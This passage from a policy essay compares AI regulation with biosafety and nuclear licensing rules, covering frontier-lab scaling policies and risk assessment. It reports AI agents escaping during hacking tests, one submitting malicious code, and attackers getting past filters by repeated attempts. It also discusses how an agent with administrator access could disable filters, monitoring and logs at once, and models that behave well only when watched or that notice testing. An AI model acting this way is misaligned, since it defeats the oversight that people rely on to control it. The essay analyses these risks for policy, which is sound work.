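Training can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice from outside. Arbel and colleagues recount an OpenAI experiment in which a programming error reversed the sign of the training objective, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate worst. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the error only after it finished. Yampolskiy's example of a cancer-curing system involves the same reversal, but the OpenAI error was accidental and produced only sexually explicit text. Arbel and colleagues want the authorities to treat such an error as a major accident.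 They want regulators to oversee a system's design, objectives, training and testing as well as its release, and they suggest requiring firms to get a licence before developing a new system.

### Agencies or courts?

Regulating before harm occurs works only if someone knows in advance what to forbid. Governments usually give this job to a specialised agency. Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* calls this approach "risk regulation" and describes the EU's AI Act as an example. Risk regulation aims to reduce harm and encourage benefits across society, and an agency usually enforces it rather than a court.

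Scherer compares agencies with courts. An agency can set rules before anything goes wrong, hire specialists and carry out its own investigations. A court has to wait until someone sues. It then hears mostly about the feature that caused the injury and very little about the technology's benefits elsewhere, so it may overestimate the danger. But a trial is very good at establishing what happened in one case and who should pay.

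Scherer also doubts that agencies keep their advantage when a technology is new. The few people who understand it can earn far more in industry than in government. Agencies write rules so slowly that a product may be obsolete or have already caused harm before the rule applies. Sometimes the only way to learn which systems are dangerous is to let people use them. His objections are especially strong for AI, where experts on one generation of systems may misjudge the next.

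His solution is for an agency to certify AI systems as safe, and for courts to limit liability for certified systems and impose strict liability for the others. Certification would be voluntary. This approach works well for ordinary products, but it would probably fail for the firm in the example above. The threat of a $500 billion disaster costs that firm only $0.2 billion a year, so it would not spend $1 billion a year on the safety measure to qualify for a certificate. It would need some other reason, such as customers who refuse to buy uncertified systems.

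Arbel and colleagues regard advance approval as necessary and lawsuits as a useful addition. Liability with optional certification is cheaper and leaves more room to experiment when a firm can pay for the damage it causes and victims can trace the damage to the firm. But if the damage would cost several times what the firm is worth, only a rule that applies in advance can change what the firm does.

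### Is the danger in the model or in its use?

Many critics accept that AI can do harm but think that regulating development aims at the wrong target. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compares a model to a web browser, a calculator or a word processor, whose makers can't guarantee that nobody will misuse them. Howard would instead regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case, arguing that AI safety is not a property of models. When a model writes a persuasive email, it has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster.

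The objection also has a practical side. *Before we can regulate AI, we need to know its boundaries*, a 2024 guest essay in Shaw Local, points out that nobody can calculate whether the model behind ChatGPT will do more harm than good, whereas a court can identify and punish a particular deepfake. In the Productivity Commission's *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate*, a specialist in consumer protection writes that existing Australian law already covers most uses of AI. Domino and Weedon worry that treating risk as a technical property of models draws attention to technical fixes and away from people's rights and the harm AI is doing to them now.

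These critics are right about many harms. Whether a hiring system discriminates depends on who uses it and on which applicants, and employment law is a sensible way to deal with it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers developed many of their tools for single-task AI and built assumptions about such systems into them. A system with one task is hard to separate from its use, but a model that can do thousands of things, many of which its developer never planned, has no single use.

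Rules about use also work only if the authorities can find and punish the user. Breaking into computers is already a crime almost everywhere, but criminals still do it, often from abroad. Arbel and colleagues argue that regulators can't realistically follow every use of a system after its release, so they have to regulate the system itself. In the Hugging Face breach, no person chose the harmful use. Under a ban on using AI to attack companies, the authorities could have punished only the developer, for how it built and contained its agents.

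Howard and his allies are right that risk, unlike hazard, depends on use, because the same model is more dangerous in a criminal's hands than in a chemist's. The same is true of uranium, but states control it anyway because its worst uses are terrible and hard to stop later. The dispute is therefore about whether a particular model is more like uranium or a calculator. The calculator is the better comparison for a model that mostly answers homework questions, but a poor one for a model that can take over a well-defended network for $168.

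Howard's objection is also a problem for people who would rather rely on lawsuits, because he opposes liability for the makers of general-purpose models too. He thinks that under such liability only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to make them. Rejecting both advance control and developer liability leaves only the user to answer for the harm, and a user is even less likely than a start-up to be able to pay $500 billion.

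Some proposals avoid choosing between regulating models and regulating their uses. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's essay in Homeland Security News Wire, proposes to "follow the harm". The law would start with the interests that AI can threaten, including privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and then impose duties on whichever systems, organisations and people affect them. The essay criticises separate rules for each technology, but its approach could still justify duties on a developer whose agents escape. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* likewise treats the harm and the actor to regulate as separate questions. On this view, a government could regulate hiring software through employers and dangerous hacking ability through developers, without choosing one target for all AI.

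### Speculation and lost benefits

Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, argues in Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026) that policymakers regulate AI for the effects it could have and ignore the effects it is having. He concludes that "we should do nothing about AI" and wait for data, so that any later rules can address real problems. Edesess (2026) takes a similar view in *We don’t know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, and welcomes the admission by Fu Hongyu, a policy lead at the Chinese company Alibaba, that the present state of knowledge is "common ignorance".

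Basharzad's evidence is mostly about the economy. He notes, for instance, that the mass unemployment some people predicted has not appeared. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts about jobs, but it has no bearing on whether a model can break into a network, which AISI can test directly. The break-ins are no longer speculative, though the sceptics have a point that their growing into a catastrophe still is.

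In the deterrence example, the $1 billion measure is worth buying only if the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.4%. The example assumes a 1% chance, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether that is closer to the truth than 0.1%, at which the measure would waste money.

Arbel and colleagues reply that the benefits of AI are just as uncertain as the dangers, so uncertainty is not a reason to prefer doing nothing. When nobody can assign probabilities and one possible outcome is catastrophic, they recommend a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They borrow this strategy from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who would reserve it for potential catastrophes.

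A well-known weakness of maximin is that doing less can also have a terrible worst case. Advanced AI might one day help stop a lethal pandemic, and strict rules might make it arrive too late. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could relax the rules in an emergency. They acknowledge that by then there may be no time left to develop anything, but argue that a small gain in readiness can't justify having no rules at all. Their reply defeats the case for no regulation, but it doesn't show how much regulation is right.

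More ordinary benefits are also at stake, such as earlier diagnosis of disease and better crop yields. Arbel and colleagues say that many of AI's benefits bring harms with them, as when automation makes society richer but puts people out of work. This is true of some benefits, but better cancer screening does not seem to bring any such harm. Their better reply is that licensing would still allow development, and that a society that goes slowly can speed up later but cannot recover from extinction. Still, if development is delayed, people will die of diseases that a faster industry might have cured. A defensible rule would therefore have to be narrow enough to leave most AI research alone.

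### Who would gain from the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the body that regulates it. The essay in Shaw Local describes a milder version, in which rules favour large firms because they can afford the paperwork and start-ups can't. City Journal warns of capture by "the loudest voices with the deepest pockets". Sharma also fears capture, and proposes licensing AI engineers as states license doctors. Engineers would set their own technical and ethical standards, which would take some control over design away from the companies. The risk of losing a licence might make it easier for an engineer to refuse a dangerous order, though it would not change the firm's reasons for giving one.

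Lawmakers can ease the burden on small firms by applying the rules only to the most capable or most expensive models. Scherer adds that lawmakers can protect an agency from political pressure, for example by making its leaders hard to dismiss, though the public then has less say in what the agency does. Neither measure solves the shortage of experts. If most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, a regulator will depend on those companies for advice and staff. This dependence is a serious drawback of licensing, but self-regulation does not avoid the problem, because the companies then hold the power from the beginning.

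A related objection is that control over development concentrates power in the state. A government that decides who may build the most capable systems could favour its friends or keep the best models for itself, and limits on open weights would let fewer people run such models independently. An article listed under AI Frontiers' *Policy & Regulation* rejects nationalising AI and recommends narrower powers, such as taxing AI and being able to pause it. The power to pause is easier to limit than ownership, and courts could review each use of it. But a government could still use it to punish a company that had annoyed it, and the power would help only if officials learned of a danger in time to act.

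### Rivals abroad

A country that restrains its own developers may let others take the lead. Arbel and colleagues accept that governments could enter a race in which even responsible ones neglect safety. But they reply that countries have escaped such races before, for example with limits on pollution, and that a country which regulates itself shows others that it is serious. They also noted in 2024 that cutting-edge research was concentrated in the United States, China and, to a lesser extent, Europe, so an agreement would need few members. The United States was then regulating AI less actively than either China or the EU.

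How much one country can achieve alone depends on which harm it wants to prevent. A national rule works quite well against agents escaping during tests, because it makes accidents less likely in every laboratory it covers. It does much less to stop hazardous weights from spreading. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers, were only months behind the leading closed models. If the United States banned its own companies from publishing such weights, American criminals could download foreign ones a few months later.

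## Biological safety rules and what AI policy has taken from them

Biologists have worked for fifty years under rules that apply before research does any harm. A laboratory works out how dangerous an organism is, chooses precautions to match and gets approval before it starts. When AI companies began writing safety policies in 2023, they borrowed this scheme and some of its vocabulary. Whether this makes sense depends on how well the biosafety rules work and how much an AI model resembles a microbe.

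### From Asilomar to local committees

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what the bacterium might do if it escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974, he and other leading scientists publicly asked laboratories everywhere to hold off on some kinds of gene splicing until they understood the danger better.

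About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Precautions could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The group put off a few experiments, including some with genes from very dangerous pathogens, because no precaution seemed good enough.

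The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. They are a condition of funding, not a law. According to an NIH brochure, an institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research must follow them even in projects NIH does not pay for. An institution that breaks them can lose its NIH funds, or may have to ask NIH's permission in advance for all such research, according to a presentation from Nova Southeastern University.

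Most of the checking happens locally. Each institution appoints an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. The committee reads proposals, inspects laboratories and decides whether the work can start. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed similar review boards for AI research.

### Risk groups, biosafety levels and the legal list

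The rules classify organisms and laboratories separately. An organism's risk group, from 1 to 4, describes how serious a disease it causes and whether doctors can treat or prevent it. Despite the name, the risk group measures hazard, because it stays the same however carefully people handle the organism. A laboratory's biosafety level, also from 1 to 4, describes the precautions that lower the risk. A manual from NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, sets out the four levels.

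| Biosafety level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary benches, handwashing, no food or drink |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, gloves, safety cabinets for work that causes splashes or sprays |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Safety cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
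| 4 | Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply or completely sealed cabinets, in an isolated zone |

Criminal law also covers some pathogens and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program lists about sixty, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. To hold one, a laboratory must register with the government and accept inspections, and its staff must pass an FBI security check. These rules apply to private companies as well as universities, whoever funds the work. Congress strengthened the programme in 2002, after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001.

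### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a university team with NIH funding wants to make the tuberculosis bacterium glow by inserting a gene, so that they can quickly see whether a new drug kills it.

The team first looks up the organism. The guidelines put the tuberculosis bacterium in risk group 3, which covers organisms that cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable or preventable. The bacterium is not a select agent, so the team does not have to register with the federal programme.

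The team then chooses a containment level. Risk group 3 usually means biosafety level 3, but the team also has to consider what it will do with the organism. Spraying it into the air would call for extra care. A weakened strain might justify a lower level, but the committee currently needs NIH's approval to lower containment for any project. An NIH (2026) comparison of current and proposed rules shows that the agency wants to stop requiring this approval for less dangerous organisms.

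The guidelines then sort experiments by who must approve them. Work with the glowing bacterium falls into category III-D, which needs the committee's approval before it starts, according to a summary from Middle Tennessee State University (2026). The committee reviews the team's training, equipment and plans for accidents, then votes. If a researcher is later exposed to the bacterium, the university must notify NIH immediately.

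If the team also wanted to make the bacterium resistant to a useful drug, and the bacterium was not known to acquire that resistance in nature, the experiment would move to category III-A, where the process is much stricter. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists this among the experiments that need approval from both NIH and the committee. The organism and the laboratory would be the same, but the experiment could now produce a more dangerous bacterium than the team started with.

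### Research that could make pathogens worse

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new abilities. Most of it is harmless. Controversy over it began in 2011, when two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters thought the work would show which natural mutations to watch for. Critics thought the teams had created a potential pandemic virus to find out whether one was possible.

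The US government issued its first policy on such research in 2012. In 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Funding resumed in 2017, with the health department reviewing the riskiest proposals. A broader policy followed in 2024, and universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

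That deadline passed without a replacement, as Reason (2025) reported. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means research that is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or easier to spread, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one.

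The drug-resistant tuberculosis experiment would fall under the outcome about resisting treatment, so the team could get federal money only if the possible consequences were not serious enough to meet the definition. For the glowing version, the lead researcher would have to state in writing that the work did not meet the definition.

In unclear cases, the researcher and a local review body of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A single independent national body then reviews the project and should make its recommendation within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declared their work harmless. If a funded project unexpectedly starts to meet the definition, the researcher has to stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to do so can lose federal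 life sciences funding for up to five years.

The older policies relied partly on lists of organisms, and the new one replaces the lists with a judgement about risk. A list misses whatever nobody thought to include, but researchers can check it to see whether the rules cover their work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the new policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. The 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

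Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to tell institutions how to apply the policy, but none seems to have done so by the end of that month. The suspension of possibly dangerous work lasts until the guidance and the new review body are in place, so the United States currently has a strict ban but very little in place for deciding which work it covers.

### Where the biological system is weak

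The system depends heavily on self-policing. The scientist who wants to do the experiment makes the first judgement about whether it is dangerous, and most members of the local committee work for the same institution, which wants the grant. Outsiders have found this hard to check because they have had to file freedom of information requests to see accident reports. NIH's August 2026 draft would require institutions to post all such reports online. It would also let a single committee member approve some lower-risk work, which would save time but remove a check.

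Accidents happen even in good laboratories. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably come from a laboratory in her building. Researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS at work in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended, and the Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one. In 2014, dozens of CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax because colleagues in a laboratory with suitable containment had not killed the bacteria properly before sending them to laboratories without it. The first laboratory's containment equipment could not protect staff in the others from this mistake.

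The largest gap is private research. A company that takes no federal money falls outside both the NIH guidelines and the 2026 funding ban, unless it works with a select agent. The new policy only encourages such companies to set up similar checks, and according to a footnote, stopping all dangerous research would take further legislation. The policy also leaves out most work done only on computers. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy calls for monitoring the use of AI in hazardous biology but not for banning it. A researcher could therefore use an AI model to design a dangerous virus without breaking the funding rules, as long as nobody proposed to make it.

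### What the AI companies copied

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels and published them in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous ability but were not yet much use to a weapon maker. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited extent. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

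Each ASL came with precautions, as a biosafety level does. For ASL-3, Anthropic planned filters to check requests and answers in real time, and slower monitoring to catch what the filters missed. It also planned to protect the model's weights, for example by giving employees only temporary access that more than one person had to authorise, and by planting fake weights to expose thieves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without protections that kept the risk acceptable. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

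Eight days earlier, Anthropic had changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, according to the company's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change may well have been reasonable, since few organisations can stop a skilled employee who is determined to steal. But Anthropic could change its own standard shortly before applying it, which a university opening a new laboratory can't do with the CDC's manual.

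Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and moved the levels to an appendix. The new version centres on thresholds for particular dangers, including two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could do far more damage. Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 in May 2026, saying it wanted to track the threat more closely.

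OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger it tracks. In biology, these are close to CB-1 and CB-2, respectively. In hacking, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI's concession about GPT-6 Astra referred to the Critical level for hacking.

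| | Biosafety rules | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The researcher proposes and a local committee approves, with NIH approving some cases | Company leaders | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| On what evidence | The organism's known record and the planned changes to it | Tests of the model and expert judgement | Tests of the model and expert judgement |
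| What follows | A specified type of laboratory, equipment and training | Filters, protection of the weights and a published report on the risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |

The evidence is often less conclusive than the labels suggest. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". CB-1 has the same problem, because the randomised trial with novices suggests that a model can do well on written tests without helping much in a laboratory.

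Outsiders have some influence over Anthropic's decisions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, questioned the method of one risk report but agreed that the risk was low. This is more scrutiny than many companies accept. However, a biosafety committee can stop an experiment by withholding its approval, and neither the trust nor METR has that power.

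### The pledge to pause

The February 2026 rewrite also dropped the promise that had given the levels their force. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

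The 2025 text of the old promise allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic admitted this publicly. But many people had understood the promise as unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong defending the rewrite, concedes that the policy was easy to read as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

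Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post accompanying the new policy. The company had found that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped its example would lead governments to act, but they had been slow to do so. It also thought that one company alone might not be able to achieve the protections needed at the higher levels. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

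The argument about competitors is the strongest of these, and supporters of regulation make it too. Anthropic in effect conceded that it could not be relied on to accept the disadvantages of caution by itself. The argument about uncertain tests is weaker. Laboratories handle an unidentified sample as though it might be dangerous until they know otherwise, and Anthropic followed the same principle when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a reason for more caution, though it makes it harder to persuade anyone else to stop.

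In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its protections (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in general release. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

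A company without a binding pledge chose to delay, which somewhat weakens the complaint that Anthropic had abandoned caution. But it set the length of the delay itself and could end it at any time. A promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and a six-week delay is a fairly small sacrifice compared with stopping until a hard security problem is solved.

### How well the comparison holds

The tuberculosis team knew its organism's risk group before it ordered equipment, but an AI developer can't look up the risk of a model that does not exist yet. It can predict from earlier models, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. The first version of Anthropic's policy tried to deal with this through a safety margin. Its tests were meant to be strict enough that a model which passed would still be safe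 after a sixfold increase in training. In 2024, the company admitted that its techniques could not support such predictions with confidence, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the margin.

Training a model does differ in this way from handling a known pathogen, but it differs much less from gain-of-function research. Nobody knew exactly what the altered bird flu would do until the researchers had made it. The 2026 policy relies on what experts would expect beforehand, and requires researchers to stop if the work turns out worse than they thought. An AI rule could do the same by requiring a forecast before training, tests during it, and a halt if the model fails a test. The forecast would be less reliable than a virologist's, so the rule would have to rely more on the tests.

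The precautions are harder to copy because no one can certify a language model's filters the way a technician can certify a safety cabinet by measuring its airflow. AISI's testers have kept finding ways past the filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that the company has built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, and that the system met the goal of at least matching the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. This should help Anthropic repair the filters sooner, but it can't show that no weaknesses remain.

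Protecting the weights looks more like ordinary containment. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which are the closest thing AI has to a biosafety level 4 laboratory. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests how many flaws a well-funded company's ordinary systems can have.

In fairness to the companies, biosafety levels also began with guesswork. The scientists at Asilomar had to guess how dangerous their experiments were, and NIH later relaxed the rules when gene splicing turned out to be safer than many had feared. AI policy may be where biology was in 1976. But a wrong guess would be worse now if the models are already dangerous, because the first gene-splicing experiments mostly involved harmless bacteria.

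Testing is also risky in both fields. Somebody has to make an altered flu virus to measure how well it spreads between ferrets, and the AI break-ins of July 2026 happened during hacking tests. Biologists manage this risk by testing under containment suited to the worst plausible result. A biosafety committee would probably have sent back a plan to test a pathogen with as little containment as those AI tests had.

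Governments could require that kind of review for AI, but NIH's way of enforcing it would not work on the companies that matter most. Universities obey the NIH guidelines because they need NIH's money, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend on investors and customers, as do the private laboratories outside the biological rules. The select agent programme is a better model for these companies because it binds everyone who holds a listed organism and carries criminal penalties. It works because officials can name about sixty organisms and toxins and test whether a sample is one of them. A government that wanted a similar list of AI models would have to decide what belongs on it and keep revising it as developers released new ones.

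## Nuclear safety rules and what AI policy has taken from them

Nuclear technology is the other precedent people cite when they want the state to treat AI as a dangerous material. Governments control it through three separate systems. Reactor licensing aims to prevent accidents. Nuclear safeguards, meaning records and inspections of nuclear material, aim to catch anyone who diverts it to make a bomb. Liability law settles who pays if an accident happens.

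Writers on AI often treat these systems as one, which can lead them to the wrong remedy. Someone worried about agents that escape during tests might call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the safeguards. But IAEA inspectors count the plutonium at a power station, while the national regulator checks whether the cooling pumps work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they compare AI with very different parts of it, from the wartime bomb project to power station safety.

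### How a reactor gets permission

In the United States, nobody may run a commercial power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It is up to the applicant to show that the plant is safe. Permission often comes in stages. In November 2026, the NRC approved the construction of four small reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, but according to Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026), the companies still need an operating licence.

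The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls for "adequate protection" of the public. Congress did not define the phrase and left its practical meaning to the regulators, as NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts. In 1956, the regulators said they would identify every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, make such accidents very unlikely, and protect the public if one happened anyway. Engineers call the use of several layers of protection "defence in depth". In a typical reactor, the fuel is a ceramic that traps most of the radioactive products. It sits in metal tubes, inside a steel vessel, inside a concrete building, and each layer is there in case the ones inside it fail.

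For about twenty years, nobody could calculate how likely a serious nuclear accident was, so engineers made pessimistic assumptions and checked that the plant would stay safe under them. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study introduced a method for estimating this likelihood, now called probabilistic risk assessment.

Analysts start by listing events that could begin an accident, such as a power cut or a burst pipe. For each event they draw a tree that branches according to whether each safety system works or fails, as NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains. A second kind of diagram, the fault tree, traces how a system could fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up the branches that end in damage to the reactor core gives the frequency of such damage. Further stages estimate how often radioactive material would escape and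 how many people it would harm.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* gives the example of a reactor that has lost its normal flow of cooling water. Five other systems could replace the flow, and their chances of failing are 95%, 26%, 12%, 32% and 28%. None is very reliable in this situation, but the core is damaged only if all five fail, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

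Under numerical goals the NRC adopted in 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to either its neighbours' existing risk of sudden death in an accident or their existing risk of death from cancer. These percentages are shares of existing risk, not the chance of a nuclear accident. An American's yearly chance of dying in any kind of accident was about 5 in 10,000 when the NRC set the goals, so a reactor should add no more than about 5 in 10 million for people living near it. The goals are policy, not regulation, but they have influenced many NRC decisions. Designers usually work with simpler targets. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives these as less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation and less than one large early release of radioactivity in 100,000 years.

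There is some reason to doubt these numbers. Devanney objects in *lies damned lies and probabilistic* that analysts would have to list every possible accident and every chain of events that could lead to one. He taught probability at MIT and thinks the NRC's version of the method is worthless. The historical record partly supports him. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had severe meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although it is unfair to hold the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl to an American goal.

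### When barriers fail together

The three Fukushima reactors melted down because one tsunami flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment they depended on. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a risk calculation that treats such failures as independent can easily go badly wrong.

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. A backup pump and a reserve pump each have a 0.01 chance of failing to start. If both fail, the containment building has a 0.1 chance of letting radioactivity out. The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 per year, or one accident every million years.

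If the pumps stand in the same basement, whatever stopped the backup pump, perhaps a flood, may have damaged the reserve pump too, so the reserve pump's chance of failing rises to 0.1. The accident rate is now ten times higher, although each pump is as reliable as before when tested alone. Each probability in the table assumes that the barriers to its left have already failed.

| Situation | Backup pump | Reserve pump | Containment | Accident rate |
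|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| The pumps share a weakness | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Whatever stops the backup pump defeats everything | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 years |

The NRC's safety advisers ran into this problem when they drafted the first numerical goals in 1980. They thought it would be hard to show with much confidence that large-scale fuel melting would happen far less often than once in 10,000 years, because of complications such as sabotage and earthquakes.

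An AI company also has several barriers, including filters, monitoring and the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. If each new attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of getting past it at least once, and someone who has found a wording that works can use it again until the company notices.

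The calculation is even less reliable when the model, unlike a flood, searches for weaknesses in the safeguards. GPT-6 Astra found its own way through AISI's well-defended network. An agent with that skill and administrator access to the computers it runs on may be able to switch off the filters, monitoring and logs together. In that case, the bottom row of the table is more accurate than the top one.

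Independent protections are still possible, but they have to work in different ways so that one trick cannot defeat them all. Unplugging a network cable works however capable the software is, as long as nobody plugs it back in. Human judgement can also help. In AISI's July incident, the last barrier was a software maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code, though nobody had planned this.

The NRC specifies the kind of attack that a nuclear power station's guards must be able to defeat, and stages mock attacks to see whether they can. This is a better way to deal with intelligent attackers than multiplying probabilities, and the NRC does not try to work out how likely terrorists are to storm a station. The AI equivalent is to give skilled people and strong models time to try to break a system's protections, which AISI and some companies already do. It is hard to decide how strong an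 attacker to plan for, since AI models get better at hacking every few months.

### Making developers prove safety

The main idea AI researchers have taken from reactor licensing is the burden of proof. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below limits the regulator has set. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that threaten global security and 1 in 1,000 for a damaging economic shock.

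Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence, drawn from the model's behaviour in tests, its internal workings and its training process. As an example of the second kind, a developer could train some models to behave well only when they think someone is watching, then see whether its staff can identify them without relying on their answers. Evidence from the training process would ideally take the form of mathematical proofs that the model will stay within safe limits. They also want evidence about the company, such as its security and its emergency plans.

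The principle behind the proposal is sensible, but its limit of 1 in 100,000 is doubtful because it has no time period or unit attached. If the limit applied to each model, and ten companies each released four models a year that only just met it, the yearly chance of a disaster would be about 1 in 2,500.

It would also be very hard to show that a model met the limit. To be 95% confident that something goes wrong in fewer than 1 in 100,000 trials, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even if all 122 runs of AISI's July hacking exercise had had no failures, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 2.4%.

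Testers can't run the trials for biological weapons. A developer would have to estimate how many people might try to make a weapon, how much the model would help them, and how often they would succeed. Even the randomised trial with novices could not settle how much AI helped them. Nobody has records to support these estimates comparable to the ones pump manufacturers have for thousands of pumps.

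In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on the inner workings of models that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and they warned that a model may notice when it is being tested.

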